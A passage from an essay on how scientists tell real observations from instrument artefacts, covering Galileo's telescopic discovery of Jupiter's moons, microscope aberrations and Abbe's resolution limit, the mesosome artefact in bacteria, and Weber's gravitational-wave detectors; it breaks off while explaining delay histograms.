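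Feyerabend adds that people could have refuted some of the telescope's results by looking at the Moon with the naked eye. Galileo described a large round cavity near the middle of the Moon, and his book has a picture of it. Feyerabend calculates that at the size shown it would be more than 3½ arcminutes wide (an arcminute is sixty arcseconds), large enough to see without a telescope, yet nobody sees it. According to Longhin, the engravings include a large crater added to emphasise how much the Moon resembles the Earth, which is a simpler explanation than bad lenses. The original drawings are vaguer. Galileo also described the cavity in words, so the engraver isn't solely responsible, but an exaggerated picture isn't evidence of a fault in the telescope. However, a reader in 1610 who had only the book could not have told whether the picture was exaggerated or the telescope was faulty.

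Other scholars dispute Feyerabend's broader account. Preston, in *Feyerabend, experts, and dilettantes*, rejects Feyerabend's view that Galileo was firmly opposed to empiricism. Fischer (1992), in *Die Wissenschaftstheorie Galileis*, argues that the telescope gave Galileo independent evidence for the new astronomy.

Biagioli points out that people commonly accepted Galileo's claims within nine months of the book's publication, which is hard to explain if the evidence was as doubtful as Feyerabend and others have argued. Sympathy with Copernicus does not explain this well, because Biagioli finds that few people discussed what the discoveries meant for Copernicus until after they had accepted them. Christoph Clavius, the leading Jesuit astronomer in Rome, confirmed the moons in December 1610 while still believing that the Earth stood still. Feyerabend's account fits Kepler better, since Kepler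 was a convinced Copernican and endorsed Galileo's discoveries in April, months before he saw the moons.

### How astronomers came to accept the moons

Kepler could not check the discovery at first because most of the telescopes available to him in Prague magnified ten times or less, and the only stronger one gave a dim, blurred image. In August he asked Galileo for a good one. Galileo replied that his best telescope was now in the Grand Duke of Tuscany's gallery and that he had taken apart his lens-grinding machine. Yet he had been sending telescopes to princes and cardinals. Kepler eventually used one that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Museo Galileo says that Galileo gave Kepler the telescope himself, but the letters Biagioli cites contradict this.

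In late August and early September, Kepler and several friends observed Jupiter through the Elector's telescope. Each man drew in chalk what he saw, out of sight of the others, before they compared drawings. They saw three of the four moons. Kepler published the results, with the names of his fellow observers, in his *Narratio De Observatis A Se quatuor Iouis satellitibus erronibus* (1611).

Because the men drew separately, they could not simply copy one another or agree out of politeness. But they all used the same telescope, so a fault in it could have misled them all. Ruling that out required other telescopes, and several people had them by the end of 1610:

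| When in 1610 | Who saw the moons | Whose telescope |
|---|---|---|
| May | Antonio Santini, a merchant in Venice | His own |
| August and September | Kepler and friends in Prague | Galileo's, through the Elector of Cologne |
| October | Thomas Harriot in England | Not Galileo's |
| November | Nicolas Peiresc and Joseph Gaultier in France | Not Galileo's |
| November and December | The Jesuits of the Roman College | Santini's and their own |

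Santini had no particular background in astronomy or optics, yet within two months of the book's publication he built a telescope good enough to show Jupiter's moons. A scratch or bubble in one of Galileo's lenses could not have produced the moons that Santini saw through his own telescope.

The Jesuits of the Roman College took longer to be convinced. They saw the moons on 22 November and on several nights after that, but Clavius wrote that they were still not sure whether these were planets. He confirmed the discovery to Galileo on 17 December. One of his colleagues, Christoph Grienberger, improved a telescope from Santini until it magnified 34 times, and thought it better than those Galileo had sent to Rome.

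In April 1611 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading Jesuit theologian, asked the mathematicians of the Jesuits' Collegio Romano whether the new observations were sound. They confirmed that four bodies moved rapidly around Jupiter and that Venus showed phases like the Moon's. They also agreed that the Moon looked uneven through the telescope, but one of them, Christoph Clavius, thought it more likely that its surface was smooth and that some parts were denser than others. He accepted the pattern of light and dark that the telescope showed but disagreed with Galileo about its cause.

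Galileo did little to help other astronomers check his observations. He did not tell readers how he ground his lenses, what size they were, or that he covered the outer part of the front lens to sharpen the image. According to Biagioli, he expected others to confirm his claims easily and worried that they would then beat him to the next discovery. He gave telescopes to princes and cardinals because they could vouch for him without competing with him. Astronomers who wanted to check his report of Jupiter's moons mostly had to find or make their own telescopes, which made their agreement more convincing. They confirmed the moons even though Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe for about two months of 1610.

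A fault common to all telescopes of this design could still have produced false moons. The best argument against this came from the moons' periods, the times they take to go round Jupiter. Galileo published figures for all four in 1612. Longhin, drawing on work by Alessandro Bettini, gives them as 1.76, 3.53, 7.16 and 16.3 days, against modern values of 1.77, 3.55, 7.1 and 16.75. An astronomer who knew the periods could predict where each moon would be and look for it there. It is hard to think of a lens defect that would make one dot repeat its movements every 42 hours and another about every 16 days. These figures came too late to influence the Jesuits' decision in 1610, but the nightly positions in Galileo's book already showed the same kind of regularity.

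### Kepler's theory of the telescope

In *Dioptrice* (1611), Kepler traced rays of light through pairs of lenses and showed why Galileo's combination magnified. He also described a telescope with two convex lenses, which astronomers later adopted.

Feyerabend holds that only a new theory of telescopic vision could have separated real objects from false ones, and that Kepler's theory was false. Kepler assumed that people see an image at the point where the rays entering the eye would meet if extended backwards. An ordinary magnifying glass can test this. If an object is at a distance u from a lens of focal length f, and u is less than f, the backward rays meet at a distance uf/(f − u) from the lens. With a focal length of 10 centimetres, an object 9 centimetres away should appear at 90 centimetres, one 9.9 centimetres away at nearly ten metres, and one 10 centimetres away infinitely far off.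 In fact people see the object a little enlarged and about where it really is.

Feyerabend is right about this rule, but the case for the moons did not depend on it. Galileo needed to know only which side of Jupiter the dots were on and roughly how far to that side, not how far away they seemed. By tracing the rays, Kepler explained how the telescope preserved these directions. The order of events also counts against Feyerabend, since the Jesuits had used other telescopes and repeated observations to confirm the moons before Kepler published his theory of the telescope.

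### What Galileo could not see

Astronomers can now calculate where each of Jupiter's moons was on any night in 1610 and compare the result with Galileo's drawings. The drawings match the calculated positions closely. Longhin used planetarium software to work out which dot was which moon, then fitted an orbit to each. The resulting periods agree with the modern ones, with uncertainties of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent.

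Many moons are missing from Galileo's drawings of Jupiter. In 1964 the astronomer Jean Meeus showed that all four of the planet's large moons were potentially visible on 7 January 1610, when Galileo saw three. Io and Europa were so close together that he drew them as one star. Bernieri (2012), in *Learning from Galileo's errors*, puts the gap between them at nine arcseconds and finds that Galileo could separate two moons only when they were at least about twenty arcseconds apart. On 8 February, with Io and Europa nineteen arcseconds apart, Galileo wrote that he could not tell whether he was looking at one star or two.

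Galileo missed moons close to Jupiter. Meeus found that he could not see them within about three Jupiter radii of the planet's edge, and Bernieri puts the limit at about two and a half. Longhin counts 33 cases in which Galileo did not record a moon that was neither in front of Jupiter nor behind it, almost always because it was too near the planet. Io, the innermost of the four moons, accounts for 17 of these cases. So an empty space beside Jupiter in one of his drawings is no evidence that no moon was there.

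The cause was probably Jupiter's glare. Bernieri says the planet was about seven magnitudes brighter than its moons, or roughly 600 times as bright. The tests on churches and ships would not have revealed the problem, because they did not involve looking for a faint point beside a bright light. Galileo could have tested for it on Earth by placing a pinhole lamp at different distances from a lantern.

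Galileo also overestimated the moons' distances from Jupiter by a factor of about 1.4. He told readers that they could measure small angles by covering the front lens with plates that had holes of different sizes, but Bernieri points out that this cannot work, because a smaller hole does not narrow the field of view. Longhin suspects that Galileo instead compared the distances with Jupiter's width, which he assumed was one arcminute. The width was between 38 and 45 arcseconds, which would explain most of the error. It did not affect the periods, because multiplying every distance by the same number does not change when a moon returns to the same place.

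One of Galileo's drawings, dated 12 February, has a moon on the wrong side of Jupiter. He travelled from Venice to Padua that day, and Longhin thinks he may have made the drawing later from memory.

### When a test on Earth applies to the sky

A test on known objects carries over to new ones only if the new objects act on the instrument in the same way. A telescope responds only to the light that reaches it, and light from a distant ship and light from Jupiter both arrive as nearly parallel rays. If glass bends both in the same way, tests on ships are good evidence that the telescope shows directions in the sky correctly, even if Jupiter is nothing like a ship, as the Aristotelians rightly said it might be. To reject that evidence, they would have had to argue that glass bends light from the heavens differently.

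Galileo could also test this on stars people already knew. In his drawing of the Pleiades, a star cluster, he used larger symbols for the stars visible to the naked eye. Readers could compare these with the sky, and if the telescope had doubled or badly displaced them, readers would have had reason to distrust the new stars. Longhin matched almost all the stars in the drawing to a modern picture, though the drawing distorts their spacing. Since 1979, space probes have also photographed Jupiter's moons up close, a kind of check that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks is possible for telescopes but not for microscopes.

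The tests on earthly objects were a much poorer guide to fine detail in the sky. In July 1610 Galileo turned his telescope on Saturn and saw what looked like one large body with a smaller one on each side. He was looking at the planet's ring, which his telescope was too weak to show clearly. Christiaan Huygens identified it in the 1650s. A Venetian senator looking at a blurred church could fill in the missing detail because he knew what churches looked like, but nobody had seen a planet with a ring.

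## Telling real structure from artefact: the microscope

Galileo's critics could check his telescope by looking at a church through it and then walking up to the building. Microscopists cannot check an image of a blood cell this way, because the cell is too small to see with the naked eye. A small round body in the image may be part of the living cell, or it may come from the lenses or from damage done while preparing the specimen. Microscopists needed about two centuries to deal with the worst faults of their lenses. Later, when they had far better instruments, their preparation methods still led them to believe for some fifteen years in a part of the bacterial cell that does not exist.

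### Why early users distrusted the microscope

Hacking explains in *Microscopes* that opticians polished a lens by rubbing it at random, which gives the glass a spherical surface. This surface does not focus all the light from one point to a single point. Rays at an angle i to the axis of the lens share a focus only as far as sin i equals i, with i in radians. The two differ by about 0.1 per cent at 5 degrees, but by nearly 5 per cent at 30 degrees. The outer part of the lens therefore focuses light in a different place from the middle. This defect, called spherical aberration, turns a point on the specimen into a smear.

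A simple lens also has chromatic aberration, because glass bends blue light more than red. An observer who focuses the red image sees it on top of a blue smear. Galileo's telescope had the same fault, but its users could learn which fringes to ignore by looking at familiar objects such as churches and ships. Microscope users had few such objects. The aberration was also worse in a microscope, because its front lens sits close to the specimen and takes in light at steep angles.

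In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Bichat's reason, quoted by Hacking, was that when people observe in obscure conditions "each sees in his own way and according as he is affected". If two people look at the same blur and report different things, their reports depend more on the observers than on the specimen.

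Agreement between observers would not have been enough to show that a structure was real either. As late as the 1860s, microscopists debated whether the globules they saw in living material were real. The globules were artefacts. A lens that spreads every point into a small disc can make very different textures look like heaps of little balls, and everyone with a similar lens will see them.

Bichat lost little by his refusal. An optician can largely cancel chromatic aberration by joining two lenses made of different kinds of glass. Few people tried hard to do so, because Isaac Newton had written that it was physically impossible. Such lenses existed by 1758, yet microscopes improved slowly. A historian who measured the finest detail that surviving instruments could show found an early peak around 1660, then a slow rise, then a leap around 1870. Hacking thinks people discovered few memorable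 facts with a microscope before 1860.

Some early microscope users got much better results than their equipment should have allowed. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who made a separate lens for each specimen, produced remarkably accurate drawings in the seventeenth century. Hacking suspects Leeuwenhoek's secret was how he lit the specimen. Leeuwenhoek seems never to have taught the method publicly, so others could not easily repeat his results.

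The advance after 1860 owed a great deal to chemistry. Most living material is transparent, and new aniline dyes made microbes and much else far easier to see. But most of these dyes are strong poisons, so the microscopist usually saw a dead cell, and often a damaged one, which gave people a new reason to doubt what they saw.

### Abbe's theory and the limit of resolution

Ernst Abbe, a physicist at Carl Zeiss's optical firm in Jena, wanted to know how close together two lines can be before a microscope merges them into one. People had generally assumed that a microscope works like a magnifying glass. On that view, the specimen lets more light through in some places than in others, and the lenses spread this pattern over a larger area. Better lenses should then reveal finer detail without limit.

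Abbe studied diatoms, tiny sea organisms with close and evenly spaced lines on them, and then artificial gratings, which have even more regular slits. When light passes through a grating, some of it goes straight on and the rest leaves in a few definite directions. The first of these diffracted rays leaves at the angle where light from each slit is exactly one wavelength out of step with light from the next. If the slits are a distance d apart, the wavelength of the light is λ, and the space between the grating and the lens has a refractive index n (about 1 for air and 1.5 for oil), this angle θ satisfies

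n sin θ = λ/d.

The finer the grating, the more widely the diffracted rays spread.

The light that goes straight on carries no information about the spacing of the slits, so a lens that catches only this light gives an evenly bright patch. If the lens also catches a first diffracted ray, the two sets of waves overlap in the image, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others. This produces stripes whose spacing equals that of the slits multiplied by the magnification. Rays from wider angles sharpen the edges of the stripes.

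Whether a microscope can show the slits therefore depends on how wide a cone of light its front lens accepts. If the lens takes in rays up to an angle α from its axis, its numerical aperture, NA, is n sin α. With light shining straight through the specimen, the first diffracted ray gets in only if λ/d is no larger than NA, so the finest visible spacing is λ/NA. A microscopist can do better by tilting the light until the direct ray only just enters at one edge of the lens. The diffracted ray can then enter at the opposite edge, which doubles the available range. The limit becomes

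d = λ / (2 × NA).

Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and a good lens used with oil has a numerical aperture of 1.4. The smallest spacing it can show is 550/(2 × 1.4), or about 196 nanometres. Without oil, the aperture cannot exceed 1, and a lens with an aperture of 0.95 can show nothing finer than about 289 nanometres. A typical bacterium is about 1,000 nanometres wide, so a good microscope can show one. Its outer membrane is less than 10 nanometres thick, so neither lens can show the membrane's two sides separately at any magnification.

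The theory also shows how a perfectly made lens can give a false picture. If someone blocks the first diffracted ray on each side of the direct beam and lets the second through, the image has twice as many lines as the grating. The lines are sharp and regular, so an observer couldn't tell from the picture alone that half of them are false.

Many microscopists resisted Abbe's theory, especially in England and America, whose makers had dominated the market for a century. Commercial rivalry was one cause, but Hacking finds another in successive editions of *The Microscope*, the standard American textbook, by Simon Gage. Gage quoted a president of the Royal Microscopical Society who had concluded from Abbe's work that microscopic vision could not be compared with ordinary vision. In the 1901 edition, Gage reported that many people still preferred the older view, that a microscope forms images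 as the eye and the camera do. In the 1916 edition, he admitted that some striking experiments supported Abbe, but objected that they used conditions that never arise in ordinary work. He kept this passage essentially unchanged in the 1941 edition.

That objection had some merit, since Abbe had worked out his theory for gratings and a cell is not a grating. But it largely fails, because any pattern of light and dark is mathematically equivalent to a sum of many gratings with different spacings, and the limit applies to each of them.

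Abbe's theory did not require anyone to throw away the better pictures from earlier microscopes. Detail that repeats every 10,000 nanometres, roughly the width of a large blood cell, sends its first diffracted ray only about 3 degrees from the direct beam, because the sine of the angle is 550/10,000, or 0.055. Even a poor lens catches that ray and several beyond it. The old and new theories therefore give the same results for coarse structure and differ on detail close to the limit. Hacking says people before Abbe rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes, though their theory was wrong. They were right mainly about things large enough for the error not to matter.

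### Hacking's checks on an image

A microscopist can use Abbe's formula to calculate how fine a detail the lens can show, but not to tell whether a particular dot belongs to the specimen. Hacking thinks people decide that mostly by what they can do with the specimen, and he advises interfering with it.

Hacking's first example is microinjection. The experimenter makes a fine glass needle under the microscope, pushes it through the wall of a cell, and turns a screw on a hand-sized plunger until fluid oozes from the needle's tip. Hacking, who describes himself as inept, burst the cell. The philosopher Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, describes this as introducing a known cause before the image forms and looking for its effect. An artefact such as a bubble in a lens would not burst just as the needle reached it. But the test is evidence only for structures that the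 needle affects. A microscopist who injects fluid into a cell learns that the cell has a wall and an inside, but learns little about a speck nearby.

Another check is to view the same specimen with instruments that rely on unrelated physics. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, contain small dark dots. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they show up in a beam of electrons without any stain. Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove that the dots were artefacts of the electron microscope. He fixed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then stained the slices that had striking arrangements of dots and found the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light that the specimen absorbs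 and re-emits at a different wavelength. The dots were in the same places, and Hacking reports that Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong.

The arrangement of the dots made the evidence strong. Suppose a slice has 100 places where a dot could appear, and each microscope shows five dots. If the two sets of dots were unrelated, they would match exactly about once in 75 million slices. Hacking concludes that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated physical processes had produced the same pattern of artefacts.

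This reasoning rules out two separate accidents, but not a single cause that affects both pictures. Nederbragt (2003), in *Strategies to improve the reliability of a theory*, points out that the dots could have formed when the blood was collected, stored or prepared, in which case both microscopes would show them accurately. Hacking allows that his argument is not conclusive, and that microscopy cannot establish what a dense body is without biochemistry.

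Hacking's other check uses the lettered grid. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter at the corner of each square, and shrink it photographically. They then deposit metal on the result to make a disc barely visible to the naked eye. A user sees the same letters as in the drawing through almost any kind of microscope. This is calibration with a known object, as when Galileo looked at a church, except that people know the grid because they drew it and shrank it, rather than because they could walk up to it.

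This argument is circular. Hacking says he can trust the microscope because he knows how people made the grid, and can trust the way they made it because he can check the result with a microscope. The circularity is fairly harmless because the test could fail. A bad lens or a bad reduction would normally give an illegible blur. Two faults could produce the original alphabet only if they happened to cancel, and they would have to cancel again in every other kind of microscope. However, the grid tests no detail finer than its letters, and because it is metal, it can survive a chemical treatment that would ruin a cell.

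### Van Fraassen's reply

Van Fraassen thinks science aims at theories that are correct about whatever people can observe without instruments. Someone can accept and use such a theory without believing its claims about everything else. He calls this view constructive empiricism. The moons of Jupiter count as observable, because a person who travelled there could see them unaided, but a paramecium, a single-celled organism, is not observable, because nobody can shrink to its size to look at it.

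In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) compares a microscope's images to rainbows. Two people who look at a rainbow see it in different places, so it is not a coloured arch standing in the sky. Yet cameras record it, and it always appears at an angle of 42 degrees. He calls such things public hallucinations, and suggests that a microscope makes them too. He grants an important difference, that people can consistently treat a microscope's image as a picture of a real object, but he denies that they have to.

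To explain why, van Fraassen uses the reflection of a tree in water. People know that the reflection is a picture of the tree because they can also look at the tree and work out how the positions of the tree, the reflection and the eye are related. With a paramecium, he says, they can see only the image. They assume that it stands in the right relation to an object, but they cannot look at both and compare.

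The lettered grid seems to meet this demand, since its makers have seen the original drawing. But they have seen the shrunken version only through an instrument, so they still have to assume that the reduction preserved the letters' shapes. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's reply to Hacking formally correct but fundamentally unsatisfying.

One reason to find it unsatisfying is that people could shrink the drawing in stages and check with the naked eye that the first several reductions preserved the letters. They could also look through the microscope at letters just large enough to read without it. Someone who doubted the next reduction would have to suppose that the process starts to fail, or the microscope starts to give false images, just when the letters become too small to read unaided. That size varies from person to person and has no effect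 on how the camera or the lens works.

This doesn't refute van Fraassen, who claims only that reason does not compel belief. In his best example, experiments seemed for decades to show that nature consists of tiny enduring particles, but physicists then found that the number of particles can be indefinite and can differ from one observer to another. Someone who had declined to believe in such particles would not have been irrational. Van Fraassen also says he would not much mind if readers rejected his view for optical microscopes, as long as they accepted it for electron microscopes.

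Hacking's checks give good grounds for thinking that a feature of the image comes from the specimen, not the optics. Van Fraassen shows that anyone who believes this is going beyond what people have seen. But his doubt applies equally to everything too small to see, so it cannot help a microscopist who suspects that one of two dots is an artefact. She would do the same experiments whichever philosopher she agreed with, though Hacking would use them to find out whether the dot exists in the living cell, and van Fraassen to find out whether it appears again when she prepares the cell differently.

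### The mesosome

An electron microscope can show much finer detail than a light microscope, but a biologist has to prepare a cell extensively before viewing it. The specimen must withstand a vacuum, be thin enough for electrons to pass through, and contain heavy elements for contrast. From 1958 many bacteriologists used a procedure that Antoinette Ryter and Eduard Kellenberger had refined. They fixed the contents of the bacteria in place with a chemical called osmium tetroxide, embedded the cells in a solid material, and cut them into extremely thin slices.

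The slices showed bag-shaped folds of membrane inside many bacteria. George Chapman and James Hillier had already seen them in 1953 and called them peripheral bodies. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James found one in the middle of a cell of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome, or middle body. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* that Woutera van Iterson, head of the Amsterdam laboratory where he worked, thought the folds were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

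The mesosome also seemed to explain how a bacterium separates the two copies of its DNA before it divides, since bacteria lack the apparatus that does this in larger cells. François Jacob and his colleagues proposed in 1963 that the DNA is attached to the cell's membrane, and that new membrane grows between the copies and pushes them apart. In slices of *Bacillus subtilis*, the mesosomes often touched the DNA. Ryter cut cells into series of slices and proposed that a mesosome holds the DNA to the membrane and then splits in two. *Escherichia coli* divides without mesosomes of this kind, so people had to suppose that its DNA is attached directly to the membrane.

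Around 1967 Nanninga began to study *B. subtilis* by freeze-fracture, a method that Hans Moor and his colleagues had invented in Zürich. The biologist freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, and coats the broken surface with metal at an angle, so that raised parts cast shadows. He then cleans away the cells and views the metal replica in the electron microscope. The method needs no chemical fixative. Moor had found that frozen yeast cells could keep growing after they thawed, which is good evidence that freezing does not greatly disturb them.

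Nanninga concluded that unfixed cells contained no visible mesosomes. He then treated cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, and the mesosomes appeared. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by someone who joined the same laboratory as a student, gives the same account.

| Preparation of *B. subtilis* | Mesosomes visible? |
|---|---|
| Osmium fixation, then thin slices | Yes |
| Freeze-fracture without fixation | No |
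| Osmium fixation, then freeze-fracture | Yes |

The first two results alone would not have settled whether the fixative created the mesosomes or freeze-fracture failed to show them. The third result shows that freeze-fracture can reveal a mesosome when one is present. The third preparation differed from the second only in the use of osmium, so osmium is the likely cause of the mesosomes.

The theory of freeze-fracture was itself in dispute. Moor and Kurt Mühlethaler thought the break ran along the surfaces of a membrane, while Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it split the membrane down the middle. Nanninga made replicas of both halves of the same broken bacterium, and his results supported Branton. But his case against the mesosome did not depend on who was right, because the fixed and unfixed cells he compared had broken in the same way.

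Other scientists were slow to accept this. Nanninga met disbelief at conferences, and sometimes open hostility. He ended a 1971 paper by advising only some care over the structure of mesosomes in chemically fixed cells, though he privately held a stronger view. His own earlier work may not have helped. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, lists 1968 papers by Nanninga and by Charles Remsen whose titles announce the structure of mesosomes in freeze-etched cells, so freezing had not at first seemed to cast doubt on mesosomes. Later titles in the same list show opinion changing. The title of a 1976 paper by M. T. Silva and colleagues asks whether mesosomes are real structures or artefacts, and that of a 1981 paper by Hans Ebersold and colleagues calls them "method dependent artifacts". By the early 1980s, nearly thirty years after Chapman and Hillier first saw mesosomes, microbiologists had largely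 stopped regarding them as real structures.

Chemical fixation can distort other membranes too. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* describes a line of human cells in which a different fixative shrank small compartments, possibly by drawing out water. The membranes around them did not shorten, so round compartments became irregular. The paper's own specimens showed the same pattern, with crumpled membranes after chemical fixation but never after rapid freezing under high pressure.

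### How the mistake came to light

Philosophers often call a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. Skaer's dense bodies are a small example. In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to argue that robustness is a poor guide to what is real. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) summarizes his case. For fifteen years, electron microscopists took results from a variety of preparation techniques as support for mesosomes, then decided that the techniques had produced them. Rasmussen also saw this as a clear example of the experimenter's regress, because the scientists judged experiments by their results. If a preparation counts as good only when it shows mesosomes, one that shows none can't be used as evidence against them.

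This kind of circular reasoning is easy to fall into. Nederbragt, a pathologist who advised on experiments in which bacteria enter animal cells, says that when a new student fails to find bacteria inside the cells, the group asks whether he mixed his solutions properly and doesn't worry about the theory. That is usually sensible, since students make many mistakes. But microscopists who explained away freeze-fracture results in this way could have gone on believing in the mesosome indefinitely.

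Rasmussen thought that other things influenced the outcome, including negotiation within research groups and a lack of support from biochemistry. He had studied an earlier dispute over mitochondria, in which Keith Porter and George Palade prevailed over Fritiof Sjöstrand. Porter and Palade used the electron microscope to locate chemical reactions that biochemists had already identified in separated parts of cells, while Sjöstrand relied on the microscope to establish the chemistry. Biochemists looked for a distinctive activity in mesosomes too, but found none.

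The philosopher Sylvia Culp only partly accepted Rasmussen's history. In *Defending Robustness* she argues that a fuller reading of the research shows that the more robust evidence was against mesosomes. That evidence kept growing while new support for mesosomes stopped, and the techniques that produced them shared more assumptions than the techniques that did not. She concludes that microscopists used robustness to expose the artefact and were right to do so. Allchin agrees with her.

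Hudson rejects this account. He thinks microscopists first worked out which procedure was reliable and then believed what it showed, a method he calls reliable process reasoning. He later extended the argument in a book, *Seeing Things*, which puts him at odds with a view widely held among philosophers of science, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Nederbragt objects that people re-examine a procedure only when something has made them doubt it. In his view, the reassessment Hudson describes resulted from doubts about the mesosome, so it cannot explain how those doubts arose.

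Rasmussen is right that counting how many methods agreed would have given the wrong answer in the 1960s, but this is no argument against relying on agreement between independent methods. The older techniques mostly began with chemical fixation, so one error could affect them all. Culp and Nederbragt better explain why anyone became suspicious. A very different technique had given a different answer. But disagreement alone could not show which technique was at fault, and on that question Hudson's account fits the evidence best. Yeast survived freezing, which was a reason to trust that technique, and Nanninga's fixed and frozen cells were a reason to blame the osmium.

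The artefact may still contain some information. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, scientists grew *B. subtilis* for twelve hours with and without a toxic substance. They often saw folds like mesosomes in the poisoned cells, but the folds were not conspicuous in the others. Other scientists have seen the same thing with antibiotics. If both groups go through the same preparation, the fixative alone cannot explain the difference, and the poison probably altered the membrane. The folds are not real anatomy, but they may help answer a different question, as the sparkles on a sonogram of a kidney stone do.

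### When different microscopes share one error

Using more microscopes cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose that a cell lacks a certain structure, but the preparation has a 5 per cent chance of creating it, in which case every microscope will show it. Suppose also that each microscope has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing the same appearance through a fault of its own. With one microscope, the chance of seeing the false structure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5 per cent. The chance that every microscope shows it falls to about 6 per cent with two microscopes and about 5.1 per cent with three. Adding more will never bring it below 5 per cent, although a different preparation might.

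A list of steps helps an investigator find such errors only if it includes everything that happens to the specimen before each picture. Skaer's two microscopes used different physics, but the platelets went through the same steps until he stained them. The bacteriologists who believed in mesosomes fixed their cells in many different ways, but they still used chemicals. Software can also be a shared step, as when the same neural network reconstructs the images from two microscopes.

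Microbiologists now look out for this problem. *The Stack* reports piles of membrane-covered discs in an Antarctic bacterium, a structure its authors believed nobody had described before. They name mesosomes as one of the two most common artefacts of conventional preparation, along with false ropes of DNA. They examined the bacterium with more than one technique, and the discs looked like parallel sticks or ovals depending on the technique and the direction of the cut.

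A still better check uses no microscope. In the experiments that Nederbragt describes, a biologist puts bacteria on a layer of cells from a cow's udder, kills the bacteria outside the cells with an antibiotic, then bursts the cells and spreads their contents on a plate. Each surviving bacterium grows into a colony that she can count. She concludes that the survivors were inside the cells. But perhaps the cells release an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic near their surface, and the survivors were outside. A second antibiotic would not help her much, because the method would work on largely the same principles. An electron microscope would help, since it can show where the bacteria are whether or not the antibiotic worked.

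Nederbragt reviewed eighteen studies of this kind, published between 1916 and 1982, and found that most used at least two different methods. In 1979 T. L. Hale and colleagues used a stain, fluorescent antibodies and an antibiotic, and in a separate study they used the electron microscope. In an electron microscope image, a bacterium lying in a fold of the cell's surface can look as if it is inside the cell, so they coated the outer surface with thorium, a heavy metal, and checked that no coated surface surrounded the bacteria. Their colony counts could also guard against an artefact like the mesosome, because a chemical fixative that might create a false shape in a picture cannot make a colony grow on a plate.

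## Feeding in a known signal: Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

Galileo and the microscopists could test their instruments on familiar objects. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had no known gravitational wave to test his detectors on, because nobody had detected one or could produce one strong enough to register. He announced in 1969 that he had detected some, but by 1975 almost all other physicists had decided he was wrong. They had fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors to find out what these could register, and they had found serious errors in his analysis.

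### Whether there was anything to detect

According to general relativity, matter curves space and time. When matter accelerates violently and unevenly, as in a collapsing star, the change in curvature travels outwards as a wave at the speed of light. A passing wave stretches an object in one direction while squeezing it at right angles, then does the opposite half a cycle later. The effect is tiny because gravity is very weak. Logan points out in *Gravitational waves*, a 1973 review, that if only gravity held a hydrogen atom together, the radius of its innermost orbit would be ten trillion light years.

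Logan adds that when Weber made his first plans in 1959, it was not completely clear that relativity allowed for observable waves. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, notes that Einstein once thought the theory did not predict gravitational waves but later changed his mind. By the early 1970s the dispute was mainly about how strong the waves were. Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, wrote that checking the details of gravitational theory mattered less than finding out whether large pulses reached the Earth several times a day.

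### Weber's bars

Weber's main detectors were solid aluminium cylinders. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) gives their size as 153 centimetres long and 66 centimetres in diameter, and each weighed about 1.4 tonnes. Like a tuning fork, a bar has a natural frequency, which is roughly the speed of sound in the metal divided by twice the bar's length. Sound travels through the bar at about 5,100 metres a second, so its natural frequency should be 5,100/(2 × 1.53), or about 1,667 cycles a second, close to the roughly 1,660 at which Weber's bars rang. He expected the waves from a collapsing star to sweep through this frequency.

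A short pulse would set a bar ringing for about thirty seconds, and crystals glued around its middle turned the vibration into a voltage. But heat also makes a bar vibrate. At room temperature, this thermal vibration moved the ends by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ centimetres, roughly an eighth of the width of a proton. The signals Weber reported had only about as much energy as the thermal vibration.

Weber worked hard to isolate the bars from other disturbances. His technician Darrell Gretz, in a memoir for the American Physical Society (2018), describes how each bar hung by a wire in a vacuum chamber, on a support resting on alternating layers of iron and rubber. Each stage cut vibration about fivefold, so ten stages cut it by a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. A pin dropped near one of the laboratory's seismometers sent its needle to full scale, but the bars did not respond even to the ground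 waves from hydrogen-bomb tests.

Weber kept one bar at Maryland and another at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. A gravitational wave would cross that distance in at most 3.3 thousandths of a second, so it should excite both bars almost at once, while a lorry outside one laboratory would excite only one. But the two records were not fully independent. A telephone line carried the Argonne signal to Maryland, where Weber recorded both signals in the same room. Logan called this a possible serious weakness because a strong enough disturbance in that room could affect both records.

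Electrical or magnetic activity over a wide area could also have caused the coincidences. Tony Tyson of Bell Laboratories and two colleagues found a weak correlation between 262 of Weber's events and changes in the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Tyson also put a radio receiver on a roof at Argonne, without Weber's knowledge, to look for interference. According to Gretz, Tyson concluded in 1972 that electromagnetic effects could not explain the coincidences.

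### How a delay histogram works

Noise pushes each detector's output over a threshold many times a day, so some crossings in the two records will coincide by chance. To estimate how many, an analyst shifts one record by a few seconds relative to the other and counts the coincidences again. The shift separates any pair of crossings that a single wave caused, but chance coincidences remain as common. A delay histogram shows the count for each of many shifts. The counts should be roughly equal if there is only noise, but the count at zero delay should be higher than the rest if something excites both detectors together.

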